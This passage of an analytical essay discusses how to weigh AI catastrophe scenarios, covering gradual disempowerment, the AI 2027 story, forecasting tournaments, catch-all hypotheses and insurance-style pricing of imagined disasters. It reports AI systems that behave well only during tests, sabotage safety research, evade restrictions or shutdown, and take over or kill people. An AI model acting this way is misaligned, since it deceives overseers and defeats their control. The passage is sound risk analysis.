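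This approach adds detail only where someone can check it, which is an advantage over a story. But it produces a long list of open questions, which people can use to support almost any view. A sceptic may conclude that the danger is tiny because so many steps are unproven, while a pessimist may see many routes and expect one of them to work. Neither conclusion is justified until someone estimates how likely the steps are.

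Some writers describe catastrophes to win support for preventing them. Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, give examples of events in which all or almost all people die. They say these events are not inevitable, and hope that publishing the possibilities will help institutions get the public support they need to prevent them. That aim is reasonable, but a list like this will probably raise readers' estimates somewhat even if it contains no new evidence, because people tend to judge a danger as more likely when it is broken down into specific scenarios.

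### Losing influence without a disaster

For a long time, the scenario in which people might lose control of AI without any disaster had almost no detail. Jan Kulveit and five co-authors added much more in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people as well as they do partly because these systems need people. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas need people to pass them on. If AI systems can do all this more cheaply, institutions will have less reason to look after people, who will also have less power to make them do so.

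This can happen without any machine plotting against anyone. A company replaces its staff because its competitors have, and a ministry lets software make decisions because the software makes fewer mistakes. Ordinarily people can use one institution to correct another, as when voters demand that the government regulate an industry. Kulveit and his co-authors argue that this could stop working if all the institutions changed together. For example, wealthy automated companies could influence the law while machine-made media influenced what voters wanted. States funded by oil are a rough precedent, since governments that don't depend on taxing their citizens are often less responsive to them.

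A takeover story needs a sequence of events, but the danger described in "Gradual Disempowerment" has no memorable one. Kulveit and his co-authors instead explain what currently keeps institutions responsive to people and how AI could remove it. They describe the causes in detail but say very little about events. They don't need to specify which company moves first or on what day people lose control, because their argument doesn't depend on those details.

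RAND's test would not find this danger, because nobody involved aims to cause extinction. One of the paper's co-authors makes a related complaint about a survey in Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority*, saying its questions seemed to assume that people would still exist. The co-author thinks people could lose all power and die out, either quickly through a rogue AI or gradually, and that this could be more likely than not.

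One difficulty with the gradual route is that machines have been replacing labour for over two centuries, while ordinary people in many countries gained political influence. The argument depends on AI replacing nearly everything institutions need from people, which would be new. Sienicki and Sienicki add that handing decisions to machines isn't enough, because people may still be able to take those decisions back.

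Anyone who expects AI to disempower people can also easily find apparent confirmation everywhere. An office replacing its clerks with software is weak evidence of disempowerment, because we would see the same thing if AI were an ordinary technology. Cases where people try to reverse such a decision and can't would be much stronger evidence.

### AI 2027

*AI 2027* describes events in much more detail. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen worked on it full-time and published it in April 2025, with help from Romeo Dean and the blogger Scott Alexander, who rewrote several drafts to make them more engaging. In the story, AI systems come close to automating all coding by early 2027 and are far better than people at every mental task within about a year. China steals the leading company's model. Staff notice signs that the AI is sabotaging safety research, and a committee votes on whether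 to slow down. In one ending, the company keeps racing, AI systems come to run nearly everything, and in 2030 they kill almost everyone. In the other, the company switches to a safer way of building AI, and its systems do what people want.

In AXRP's *50* (2026), an episode of an AI safety podcast, Lifland says that people often predicted some kind of takeover without working out what it would look like, and that his team wanted to give others something specific to disagree with. He acknowledges that a vague claim is more likely to be true, so they tried to make their story as plausible as they could for its level of detail. For instance, they had to pick a particular goal for the AI, though he recalls giving that goal only a 10% or 20% chance.

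They also found that a story built from the most likely event at every point isn't a likely story. Lifland gives the example of a 3% chance each month that something very strange happens. An author who always chooses the most likely outcome for the coming month will write three uneventful years. But the chance of three such years is 0.97³⁶, or about 33%, so at least one strange event is twice as likely as none. Lifland thinks they probably should have included more strange events, though critics could then have picked out any of them as absurd.

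The most frightening event in the story is a misaligned AI killing everyone, which Lifland thinks probably wouldn't happen even if AI systems did take over. He puts the chance at less than 50%, because keeping people alive would take very little of the AI's resources, and says that many of the authors were close to 50% when they wrote the story.

Readers also focused on the year. Lifland says the team saw 2027 as one of the most likely years for AI to automate all human work, but this doesn't mean they thought it would probably happen by then. Someone can think 2027 is more likely than any other single year and still expect automation later, if the remaining probability is spread over the following decades. When *AI 2027* came out, Kokotajlo's median for artificial general intelligence (AI at least as good as top experts at practically all mental work) was 2028. By the time of the interview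 it was about 2030, although he still saw about a 20% chance of it arriving by the end of 2027.

The team spent a while trying to write a good ending that would work even if making AI safe took longer than two or three months. They couldn't find one that seemed realistic, because they had to make geopolitical assumptions they didn't believe. Their failure is more informative than Tom's earlier failure to picture how people would keep control of AI, because he hadn't tried very hard and they had. But they were a few people with similar views who already thought the race more likely, and they had assumed that AI would improve extremely fast. Someone who expects slower progress might find such an ending easier to write.

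The detail helped two critics, Peter Johnson and the pseudonymous blogger titotal, find faults in the model behind the dates, and the authors changed the model. Lifland was disappointed, however, that few people wrote good alternative scenarios. Without alternatives, a single detailed story can easily become the only picture people have.

### Comparing the story with 2025

In 2021, Kokotajlo had already published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a blog post that described the next five years of AI. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander says that Kokotajlo got it all right, with some exceptions. Kokotajlo predicted that the United States would restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and that AI would beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in late 2022. The rise he expected in AI-generated propaganda didn't happen.

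It was a good forecast, but Alexander is not a neutral judge because he helped write *AI 2027*. We also hear about the post because it did well, and nobody has collected the forgotten stories that other people wrote in 2021. Some of the post's success may be due to what Kokotajlo knew about AI at the time, so he might have done just as well with a list of predictions.

In February 2026, the AI Futures Project compared its own scenario, *AI 2027*, with what had happened in 2025. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* concluded that AI was progressing at about 65% of the pace the scenario had described, and that most of the scenario's qualitative predictions were on schedule.

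| Prediction | In *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's advantage over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The 65% depends on how they averaged the predictions. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule, so they averaged within each category first to keep computing power from dominating. Counting every prediction equally would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The score for how much AI speeds up research was low mainly because they had since decided that the starting value in the story was too high. One of their graphs also contained an error. The length of coding task that AI can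 complete was growing at 66% of the pace shown on that graph, but at 104% of the pace their model actually implied.

Someone who worked on the grading later wrote in a reply on the blog Second Thoughts that revenue had since moved further ahead of the story.

A scenario that sets a pace lets people adjust its dates. The story reaches its explosive year about 21 months after publication and ends that year at about 33 months. At 65% of that pace, those points would come at about 32 and 51 months, stretching the year's events from late 2027 to mid-2029. The authors then moved this range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 because they expect computing power and research staff to grow more slowly. A thin scenario such as "AI might take over one day" can't be corrected this way because it has no timeline to compare with events.

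But the grading covers only the opening chapters. A story in which AI improved quickly and remained safe would have made much the same predictions about revenue and test scores in 2025, so the grades barely help us choose between the two endings. A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* points out that nobody can yet grade the story's claims about whether the AI shares people's goals. The roughly correct predictions for 2025 mostly support the authors' judgment about how fast AI improves.

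### Five futures instead of one

Planners can avoid fixing on one story by writing several. In 2025 the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, published five scenarios for advanced AI, ranging from very rapid progress to a plateau. They are meant to let a government try out a policy in each scenario without treating any of them as the expected future. For example, training officials to test AI systems would be useful in nearly all of them, whereas a treaty to slow down a race would achieve little if progress had stalled. Toby Ord advises planning for a wide range of AI arrival dates for a similar reason.

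*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes several scenarios for how governments might respond to AI. For each one, it discusses what would have to be true for the scenario to be workable, the main difficulties and what success would look like. A tree diagram shows how one scenario could lead to another, assuming that people avoid catastrophe along the way. The diagram therefore adds detail about survival but not about catastrophe. This may be the better choice for a government, which needs to know what to do more than how it would fail.

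Having several scenarios makes it harder for readers to mistake one of them for a prediction, but it doesn't tell them how likely each one is, and people estimate those probabilities badly. The experts in Tetlock's scenario exercises gave their futures probabilities that added up to more than one. Readers may also assume that five scenarios cover every possibility, as people did when shown a fault tree with branches missing, or that all five are equally likely. In that second case, if one of the five involves very rapid progress, rapid progress gets 20%. Splitting that scenario into versions with and without a treaty would raise the figure to two in six, or 33%, even though nothing about AI had changed.

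*AI 2027* has two endings, partly because its authors worried that a single ending would make them look more confident than they were. Co-author Eli Lifland said in an interview that their next scenario would show the US government acting as they hoped it would. That scenario would be partly a recommendation, so readers would have to distinguish what the authors expect from what they only want.

### Asking for a number

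None of these scenarios has a reliable probability, but people in the AI industry often give estimates anyway, which they call p(doom). According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), p(doom) is a best guess with no scientific method behind it, and some people use "doom" to mean extinction while others include the collapse of civilisation.

The Forecasting Research Institute has tried to do this more carefully. In 2022 it ran a tournament on existential risk with 169 participants. About half were specialists and half were superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events. They made forecasts alone, then argued in teams and revised them. The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI specialist 3%. Months of argument did little to bring the two groups' forecasts closer.

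With this method, a forecaster can say 3% without describing any route to the outcome. That is partly the point, because the number should include routes that nobody has thought of. The method also avoids the problem of stories becoming more persuasive as they become less likely. But nobody can see what the number is based on, and it may not be based on much. In a separate survey, the same researchers asked members of the public about human extinction from any cause by 2100. People who answered with a percentage gave a median of 5%. People who answered in the form "1 in X", after seeing the odds of some rare events, gave about 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times smaller.

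The institute then tried to find out why sceptics and worried experts disagree. It brought together 11 people from each side for eight weeks of reading and discussion. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median worried participant spent 31. At the start, the median sceptic gave a 0.1% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the median worried participant gave 25%. By the end, the medians were 0.12% and 20%. The two sides mostly understood each other's arguments, so the disagreement wasn't a simple misunderstanding.

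They also looked for events before 2030 that would change people's minds. One of the best they found was independent testers concluding that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. But learning whether this had happened would, on average, narrow the gap by only about one percentage point. Most of the disagreement was about what would happen later and how quickly the world tends to change.

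The gap was much smaller for a broader range of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, to which the median sceptic gave a probability of 30% and the median worried participant 40%. So most of the sceptics doubted that AI would destroy humanity this century, but they weren't confident that it would turn out well. On their own, the figures of 0.12% and 20% would give the wrong idea of what the two groups disagreed about.

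The definition of catastrophe had a similar effect. The study counted only extinction or a collapse that left almost no economy or population for a million years. A future in which people are rich and numerous but have no say in anything would not count, even if it were permanent. The estimates therefore exclude the danger Kulveit and his co-authors describe, and a forecaster who thought it very likely could still have given an answer near zero.

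The forecasters' near-term record is mixed. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster expected AI to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the median specialist expected 2030. AI reached that standard in July 2025. But forecasters have also overestimated progress. In a survey about 2025 that AI Futures Project cites, respondents predicted a top score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of the year, and the best was 81%. The same respondents underestimated AI companies' combined revenue by about half.

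It is hard to know what these errors imply about the risk of catastrophe. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict higher test scores for 2025. But someone who thinks the tests measure the wrong things can expect scores to rise quickly and still expect human-level AI to be far off. The connection between test scores and extinction is even weaker.

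The institute now surveys a standing panel of experts. In its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree, before 2100, that artificial general intelligence exists. To qualify, an AI would have to outdo a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. If such an AI does arrive, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The institute thinks recent test results show that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. If so, people have less time to prepare than the panel expects, though the panel could still be right about how dangerous the systems will be.

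## How can a probability be given to dangers nobody has described?

Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of extinction from AI at 3%, and can describe three routes to it that she thinks have a combined probability of 1%. The other 2% covers every other route, and she can't estimate it by examining routes one at a time.

### The catch-all

A catch-all is the hypothesis that the truth is something not on the list of described possibilities. Without it, the probabilities of the listed possibilities add up to 100%, leaving none for anything undescribed. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, name the philosopher Abner Shimony as an early advocate, in 1970, of adding a catch-all to every such list.

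Probabilities add up to one only if they cover every possibility, and the statistician G. A. Barnard thought nobody can ever list every hypothesis that might explain a set of data. Some probability therefore has to be set aside for the unlisted ones. Barnard made this point in a discussion with Leonard Savage published in 1962 and reposted as Barnard's *The “catch-all” factor* (2015).

Adding a catch-all hypothesis makes the probabilities add up to one, but to use Bayes' rule we also need to know how probable the evidence would be if each hypothesis were true. Nobody can say this for an unstated hypothesis.

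Suppose a developer testing an AI system has 60% credence that it is safe, 20% that it recognises tests and behaves well only during them, and 20% that something else is going on. A safe system would pass the test 95% of the time and a test-recognising one 90% of the time. The system passes, but the developer has no way to tell whether systems in the "something else" category would pass 10% or 90% of the time. The developer's credence that the system is safe should rise to 74% if the figure is 10%, but only to 61% if it is 90%.

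It can still compare the two explanations it has stated. The odds of "safe" against "recognises tests" rise from 3:1 to about 3.2:1, whatever the catch-all would predict. But a developer deciding whether to release the system needs to know how likely the system is to be safe, and these odds don't settle that because they leave out the catch-all.

Giving the catch-all a probability of 1% and then ignoring it fails when something happens that none of the stated explanations would lead us to expect. *Bayesians sometimes cannot ignore* (Fitelson and Thomason, 2008) examines this kind of shortcut. Imagine an OpenAI engineer in July 2026 who sees sentences appearing in the names of folders. She gives 99% to a software fault or a colleague's prank and 1% to something else. If a fault or a prank would produce such sentences one time in 1,000, and "something else" would produce them half the time,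 the probability of the catch-all rises from 1% to 83%. If "something else" would produce them only one time in 100, it rises to 9%. In both cases the catch-all is too probable to ignore, but she can't say how probable it is because she doesn't know how often "something else" would produce such sentences.

The earlier calculations about failed searches had the same weakness. To say that good searchers would find a route to a real danger 90% of the time, we need a view about the routes they would miss.

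Steele and Stefánsson doubt that a catch-all always makes sense. To understand "everything else", a person seems to need some grasp of the complete set of possibilities, so that she can subtract the ones she can describe, but by assumption she lacks that grasp. They accept that abstractness comes in degrees, and that people can have credences in claims they can't spell out. They deny only that a rational person must have a catch-all.

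Their doubt seems less serious for AI extinction than for theories of physics, because the outcome can be clear even if nobody can describe how it would happen. "AI kills everyone by 2100 in a way nobody had described by 2026" means something fairly definite, even though nobody would be left to check. "AI permanently ruins humanity's prospects in some way nobody has described" is much less definite, because the outcome is vague too.

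### When somebody thinks of a new possibility

When someone describes a possibility for the first time, other people have to fit it into what they already believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Inductive Logic* gives the example of a newly discovered disease. Doctors diagnosing a patient can now move it out of the catch-all for undescribed causes and treat it as a separate hypothesis. Bayes' rule doesn't tell them how to do this, because it only covers learning about possibilities they had already considered.

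The economists Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, proposed a rule for such cases. When someone becomes aware of a new possibility, the ratios between the probabilities of her old ones should stay the same. If P is her credence before and P⁺ her credence afterwards, then for any two incompatible old possibilities A and B,

P(A) / P(B) = P⁺(A) / P⁺(B)

Suppose a doctor judging what illness a patient has gives flu 50%, a cold 30% and anything else 20%. She reads about a new disease and gives it 15%, all taken from "anything else", which falls to 5%. Flu and a cold keep their old values, so their ratio is still 5 to 3. A colleague who forgot to include "anything else" had flu at 62.5% and a cold at 37.5%. If he gives the new disease 20%, he should divide the remaining 80% in the same ratio, which gives 50% and 30%. The rule of keeping the ratio fixed doesn't determine how much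 either of them should give the new disease, and the colleague could give it 2% or 90% and still follow the rule.

Steele and Stefánsson argue that keeping the ratios is often reasonable but isn't a general requirement. In one of their examples, you see your partner go into your best friend's house on an evening when she said she would be working late. Suppose you give 60% to an affair, 30% to their being warm friends and 10% to their barely knowing each other. Then someone suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for your birthday, which hadn't occurred to you. Under reverse Bayesianism, you would still think an affair twice as likely as a warm friendship. But a party would explain the visit and fits much better with friendship, so you could sensibly swap the two figures.

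The ratios can also change when someone notices a new distinction but no new outcome. In another of their examples, a person wonders whether tonight's foreign film will be a thriller or a comedy. She then realises that the film's language could be easy or hard, and that the cinema's simple-minded owner would probably choose something easy. Suppose she first thought the two genres equally likely, but now gives an easy film 80% and thinks that 70% of easy films and 30% of hard ones are thrillers. Her credence in a thriller should rise from 50% to 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 30% = 62%.

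Defenders of reverse Bayesianism could say that she knew about the owner all along and should have reached 62% earlier. Steele and Stefánsson reply that she couldn't have made the inference until she thought of language difficulty. Defenders could also divide the change into two steps, in which she first adds the new possibility without changing the ratios and then learns something from it. Steele and Stefánsson find this artificial because nothing happens between the steps that she could learn from.

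In *Awareness revision and belief extension*, Roussos (2024) divides the process differently, in response to counterexamples by the philosopher Anna Mahtani. A person should first work out how her set of possibilities has changed, and only then extend her beliefs to the new set. A rule like reverse Bayesianism belongs to the second step and can't be stated properly without an account of the first.

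This order matters for new AI dangers. Suppose that in 2024 someone gave a 10% probability to AI systems seizing control and 90% to people keeping it. She then reads the paper by Kulveit and his co-authors on gradual disempowerment, a possibility she had never considered, and gives that possibility 20%.

| | Before | Keeping the old ratio | Taking it all from "people keep control" |
|---|---|---|---|
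| AI systems seize control | 10% | 8% | 10% |
| People gradually lose their influence | Not considered | 20% | 20% |
| People keep control | 90% | 72% | 70% |

Keeping the ratio makes her less worried about a takeover, which is odd, because she has learned nothing reassuring about takeovers. The last column seems more sensible, because she had been counting futures without a machine rebellion as futures in which people keep control, without noticing that they included gradual disempowerment. So before adjusting any numbers, she should ask which of her old possibilities already contained the new one.

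### Counting what has turned up only once

None of this determines how much probability a catch-all should get. According to Steele and Stefánsson, the economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin base its probability on a person's past experience of overlooking things. Karni and Vierø (2016) instead show how a person's choices could reveal how likely she thinks she is to discover consequences she can't now imagine. Her choices wouldn't show whether her estimate is accurate.

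With a long enough record, statisticians can turn past surprises into a number. The Good–Turing estimate takes its name from I. J. Good and Alan Turing, who worked together on codebreaking during the Second World War. It puts the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind at

N₁ / N

where N is the number of observations so far and N₁ is the number of kinds that have turned up exactly once. If a company has recorded 40 incidents involving its AI systems, and 10 of them are the only one of their kind, the chance that the next incident is of a new kind is about 10/40, or 25%.

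This works because, of the 40 incidents, only the 10 one-offs would each have surprised someone who knew about the other 39. A quarter of the company's incidents were therefore new relative to the rest, and the next one should have about a one-in-four chance of being new. Someone who went only by how often each known kind had occurred would give new kinds a probability of zero.

A developer could use this to judge whether its list of ways agents get round their restrictions is nearly complete. The same calculation can also be applied to dangers that people imagine. Suppose ten teams each list ways that AI could cause a catastrophe, and 15 of their 60 entries name a route that no other team named. Another entry from a similar team would be new about a quarter of the time, so it would be worth asking more teams. But this only estimates what such teams would think of, and doesn't account for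 routes that none of them could conceive of.

The method fails for one-off catastrophes. We have no record of existential catastrophes, so the formula gives 0/0. We do have a record of smaller incidents, but if we use it, the 25% is the chance that the next incident will be of a new kind, and most new incidents are minor. If one new kind in 1,000 is catastrophic, the chance that the next incident is a new kind of catastrophe is 25% / 1,000, or 0.025%. But the "one in 1,000" is a guess about events nobody has described, and it is the number we needed to estimate.

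The method also depends on future incidents coming from the same mix as past ones, a poor assumption when each new model can do things that earlier models couldn't. The estimate also changes with how finely people sort the record. If "an agent got past its restrictions" counts as one kind, there may be hardly any one-offs among the 40, but if every trick counts as a separate kind, nearly all will be one-offs and the estimate will be close to 100%.

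### Ord's one in thirty

People can still judge a probability directly when there is no usable record. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated that unforeseen human-made dangers have about a 1 in 30 chance of causing an existential catastrophe within 100 years. *The Importance of Unknown Existential Risks* (Dickens, 2020) lists this alongside Ord's other estimates, which include 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, 1 in 10 for AI that doesn't share people's aims, 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war and 1 in 1,000,000 for an asteroid or comet.

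To defend taking unforeseen dangers seriously, Ord imagines asking the scientists of 1930 to list the existential risks of the next hundred years. They would have missed most of the ones in his book. Physicists discovered nuclear fission in 1938, biologists first demonstrated genetic engineering in the 1960s, and scientists didn't seriously discuss artificial intelligence until the 1950s. Ord said in an interview that he didn't put the probability above 1 in 30 mainly because he expects people to make greater efforts against such risks.

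The thought experiment shows that lists of dangers go out of date, but it counts dangers that people later described, and none of these has caused an existential catastrophe in the 96 years since 1930. This record is only weak evidence against Ord's figure, because a catastrophe with a 1 in 30 chance of happening fails to happen 29 times out of 30, and if it had happened, there might be nobody to discuss it.

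In the same interview, Ord gave an example more relevant to thin scenarios. People had worried since 1945 that nuclear weapons might end the world, but nobody thought of nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks the sunlight, until 1982–83. Ord doesn't think the earlier worry was misguided, even though nobody had yet found a mechanism that posed a real threat. This is a fair defence of worrying before the details are known. Yet even with the mechanism known, Ord puts the chance of existential catastrophe from nuclear war at only 1 in 1,000.

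Dickens wonders if unknown dangers deserve a probability even higher than 1 in 30. In Ord's table, the most recently discovered dangers tend to have the highest probabilities, and if this trend continues, the worst ones may not have been discovered yet. But the trend could also exist because people overestimate dangers they know little about. Ord mentions that an asteroid strike seems a very plausible way to go extinct until you remember that humanity has lasted 2,000 centuries without one. New technologies have no such history to bring the estimate down. Dickens doesn't find this explanation very convincing, because today's technology is so different from anything in the past, though he is no more than 50% confident in his own argument.

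Other direct judgements differ greatly from Ord's. In 2015, Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong gave "unknown consequences" a probability of 0.1% over the same length of time, about a thirtieth of his figure. Unknown dangers are near the top of both lists, so the rankings are fairly similar despite the large difference in probability.

Dickens also tried to replace the catch-all with a complete list of categories but gave up after about a dozen. One was extinction through a worldwide loss of motivation to have children. He could think of many such categories, but they were too broad to explain where a danger would come from or how likely it was.

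Ord's 1 in 30 doesn't cover undescribed dangers from AI, because an unforeseen way for AI to cause a catastrophe would fall under his 1 in 10 for AI. Stefan Schubert, commenting on Dickens' essay, suggests that Ord's categories may be broad enough to leave few dangers outside them, though people could still be surprised by what happens within them. If so, the 1 in 10 includes some probability for undescribed dangers, but Ord's table doesn't show how much.

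### Stories and prices

Carpenter and colleagues want to make the catch-all smaller by describing more of what is in it. They sort catastrophes into those people have observed, those they have imagined but not observed, and those that "God alone knows". Catastrophes can move from unimagined to imagined, and from imagined to observed, but not back. If people waited long enough, they would observe every kind of catastrophe. "Dark speculation" is a way to learn about some of them sooner by deliberately imagining them.

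An agency, which could be an insurer, a non-profit or part of a government, writes a detailed account of a catastrophe. Underwriters, who assess risks for insurance companies, read it and estimate how often such an event would happen and how much it would cost. The agency adds their estimates to the figures for past catastrophes, publishes the account with the new total, and starts on another account.

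An event's expected loss is its frequency multiplied by its average cost. Suppose AI disasters of the kinds already observed happen once a decade and cost $5 billion each time, for an expected loss of $0.5 billion a year. The underwriters then assess five imagined kinds, giving each a 1% chance a year and a cost of $40 billion. These add 5 × 1% × $40 billion = $2 billion a year, which brings the agency's estimate to $2.5 billion a year.

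Carpenter and colleagues compare this with the estimate of an analyst who relies on history. They allow that she will pick up some of the imagined losses anyway. If π is the share she picks up, λ the frequency of the imagined events and ξ their average cost, her estimate falls short of the agency's by

(1 − π) × λ × ξ

With π at 20%, she estimates $0.9 billion a year, which is $1.6 billion too low by the agency's reckoning.

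But this measures her error against the agency's estimate, not the true total. If the underwriters had assumed the five imagined disasters were five times as frequent as they really are, the true total would be $0.9 billion. The analyst would be exactly right, and the agency's estimate would be $1.6 billion too high. Carpenter and colleagues say that even biased speculation is better than none, provided it produces new scenarios. That is true when the bias affects which scenarios people think of, but it may not hold when the bias affects the prices.

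They want thick narratives partly because mitigation depends on identifying turning points, and partly because detail gives underwriters more information. In their model, adding detail reduces the underwriters' errors but doesn't change their average estimate.

Under the proposal, writers and underwriters would work independently so that the underwriters can be sceptical. If a writer describes a lurid catastrophe, the underwriters can judge that it would almost never happen. If they overestimate its likelihood instead, the error matters most when few stories have been assessed. Suppose the underwriters wrongly put the expected loss from one story at $50 billion a year, and rightly put every other story about the same risk at $2 billion. After five stories the average is $11.6 billion, which could be enough to make a regulator ban or delay a technology. After 50 it is about $3 billion.

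### Can underwriters resist a good story?

The procedure depends on underwriters not being swayed by what they read. Carpenter and colleagues assume that the underwriters' errors about losses average out to zero. They also argue that underwriters will correct for exaggerated stories, which assumes that the more exaggerated a story is, the lower the frequency underwriters will give it. They test neither assumption, and they acknowledge that an imagined catastrophe can't be checked against reality.

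The experiments described earlier give some reason to expect that estimates for detailed scenarios will be too high. The professional forecasters in Istanbul gave the more detailed story more than three times the probability. Suppose underwriters similarly gave 0.3% a year to each of 50 separate AI scenarios whose true chance was 0.1%. The total would be 15% instead of 5%. A mix of high and low estimates would largely cancel out, but when all the estimates are too high, each new scenario adds to the error in the total.

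Research on vividness found that colourful writing on its own does little to change people's minds, which counts in the underwriters' favour. But an underwriter estimating losses does more than read. She has to suppose that the catastrophe has happened and work out what follows, and if Koehler is right, that alone could make her more confident that it will happen. An agency could reduce this problem by having one group estimate the frequency and another the losses. The US terrorism-insurance exercise that inspired the paper asks insurers mainly for losses, so insurers could do it well and still be poor judges of how often such events happen.

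Underwriters also have experience that students in experiments lack. They have seen many frightening scenarios, and their companies lose money if they charge too little and lose customers if they charge too much. That should make them good at pricing house fires and perhaps hurricanes. Their experience may help less with AI catastrophes, because there have been no claims to check their estimates against.

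A thick story will almost certainly not happen exactly as written, so the underwriters should estimate the probability of a class of similar events. But if two stories are both about power cuts, the underwriters may count the same class twice. Carpenter and colleagues recognise that events mustn't overlap if their probabilities are to be added, but somebody still has to decide where one class ends and the next begins. It would help to ask other underwriters, who haven't seen the stories, for the probability of any major AI-caused power cut, and compare their answer with the total from the stories.

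Disasters can also trigger one another, as when a power cut stops the trains and closes the banks. Carpenter and colleagues accept that their simple model leaves this out. Expected losses still add up correctly if each estimate allows for these effects, but several disasters in one year are more likely than the model implies, and governments may care most about years like that.

Even if the underwriters do well, they price only the dangers somebody has described. Carpenter and colleagues leave unimagined events out of their comparison because neither the agency nor the historical analyst can detect them. The procedure therefore shrinks the catch-all but doesn't measure how much is left in it. They warn that people who have speculated a lot may become overconfident and underestimate the remainder. Even the mechanics in the fault-tree study underestimated it.

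The agency also has to decide when to stop. Carpenter and colleagues would have it continue for as long as the next story is worth more than it costs, but that value depends largely on what nobody has imagined yet. Counting the stories that are the only one of their kind could help. If the last 20 stories all belong to kinds already on the list, another will probably add little, but if ten of them are one-offs, there is probably a lot more to find.

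This would be a less reliable guide if the danger came from an AI system that knew what was on the list. Such a system might choose a harm people hadn't imagined because they would be less prepared for it. Carpenter and colleagues therefore suggest keeping some scenarios secret from AI systems that may be hostile. Secrecy is hard to reconcile with publishing every story, and it would mean fewer outsiders could point out that a scenario wouldn't work or that its price was wrong.

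## Should a thin scenario count for less in a decision?

Suppose a government has tried every method it knows, including paying underwriters to price stories, and still has a 2% credence in a disaster it can barely describe. It has to decide whether to pay for a precaution. Some people think the missing detail should count against paying, even though the government has already allowed for it in the 2%.

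The value of a precaution depends on three quantities:

expected benefit = probability of the disaster × loss if it happens × share of that loss the precaution prevents

With the government's earlier figures, a precaution costing 10 units would prevent the whole of an expected loss of 20. Missing detail lowers the probability of the scenario if people have searched well for a route to it and found none. It also makes the loss harder to estimate, though the true loss could be larger or smaller than people fear. It probably has the most effect on the share of the loss that the precaution would prevent, because people rarely know how to stop something they can't describe. If that share is only 30%, the precaution's expected benefit is 6 and the government shouldn't buy it, although it has as much reason to worry as before. It might still spend 2 units on finding out more.

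### Pulling rough estimates towards the prior

In GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator, argues for trusting rough estimates less. He gives the example of choosing between a restaurant with 3 reviews averaging 5 stars and one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would sensibly choose the second. The beer-ranking site BeerAdvocate deals with this problem by adding ten imaginary reviews to each beer at the site's average score of 3.66. With that formula, the first restaurant would get 3.97 and the second 4.70.

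Karnofsky thinks people should make the same kind of correction when they estimate how much good an action will do. They should start from a prior, which is what they would expect of such actions before seeing the estimate. If the prior and the error in the estimate both follow a bell curve (a normal distribution), the corrected value is

(μ/σ² + x/s²) / (1/σ² + 1/s²)

where μ and σ are the prior's mean and standard deviation, x is the estimate and s is the standard deviation of its error. Dario Amodei worked out the mathematics for him.

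Suppose the prior for a project's value has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and someone estimates the value at 100. If the estimate's error has a standard deviation of 1, the corrected value is about 50. If the error has a standard deviation of 10, the corrected value is about 2. So even an estimate a hundred times the prior mean can be weak evidence if its error is large.

The government could use this formula. Suppose such precautions usually prevent an expected loss of about 5 units, with a standard deviation of 5. If the government's estimate of 20 has an error of 5, the corrected value is 12.5, and the precaution is still worth its cost of 10. If the error is 15, the corrected value is 6.5, and it isn't. The flat discount the government considered earlier, which counts all losses from thin scenarios at a quarter of their value, would treat both cases alike. Karnofsky opposes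 such discounts because the right correction depends on how rough the estimate is, how strong the prior is and how far the estimate is from the prior.

Karnofsky also applies the formula to Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger threatens to use magic powers to harm an enormous number of people unless you hand over a few dollars. If the stranger names a large enough number, the expected harm seems to outweigh any doubt about the magic. Karnofsky uses a prior with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and assumes that a claimed value of X comes with an error of X. The corrected value is then X/(X² + 1), which is about 0.1 for a claim of 10 and 0.001 for a claim of 1,000, so the larger threat should carry less weight.

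This result doesn't transfer easily to AI. The stranger can keep raising the number, but an estimate of a 2% chance of extinction can be too low by at most a factor of 50, and we know roughly how many people are alive. The loss becomes open-ended mainly when someone counts all the people who might live in the future.

The size of the adjustment also depends heavily on the assumption of a bell curve. Toby Ord, commenting on the essay, agreed that people should adjust their estimates but denied that the right prior for Pascal's mugging is normal or log-normal. A prior can instead have a fat tail, meaning that extreme values are rare but much less rare than a bell curve implies. Suppose 999 projects in 1,000 follow the earlier pattern and one in 1,000 is worth 100. The average value rises only from 1 to 1.1, but an estimate of 100 with an error of 10 should now stay at about 100 instead of falling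 to 2. The project is almost certainly the one in 1,000, because an ordinary project's estimate would have to be nearly ten standard deviations too high to reach 100. If the error is 50, about one ordinary project in 40 would get an estimate that high by mistake, and the corrected value is only about 1.7.

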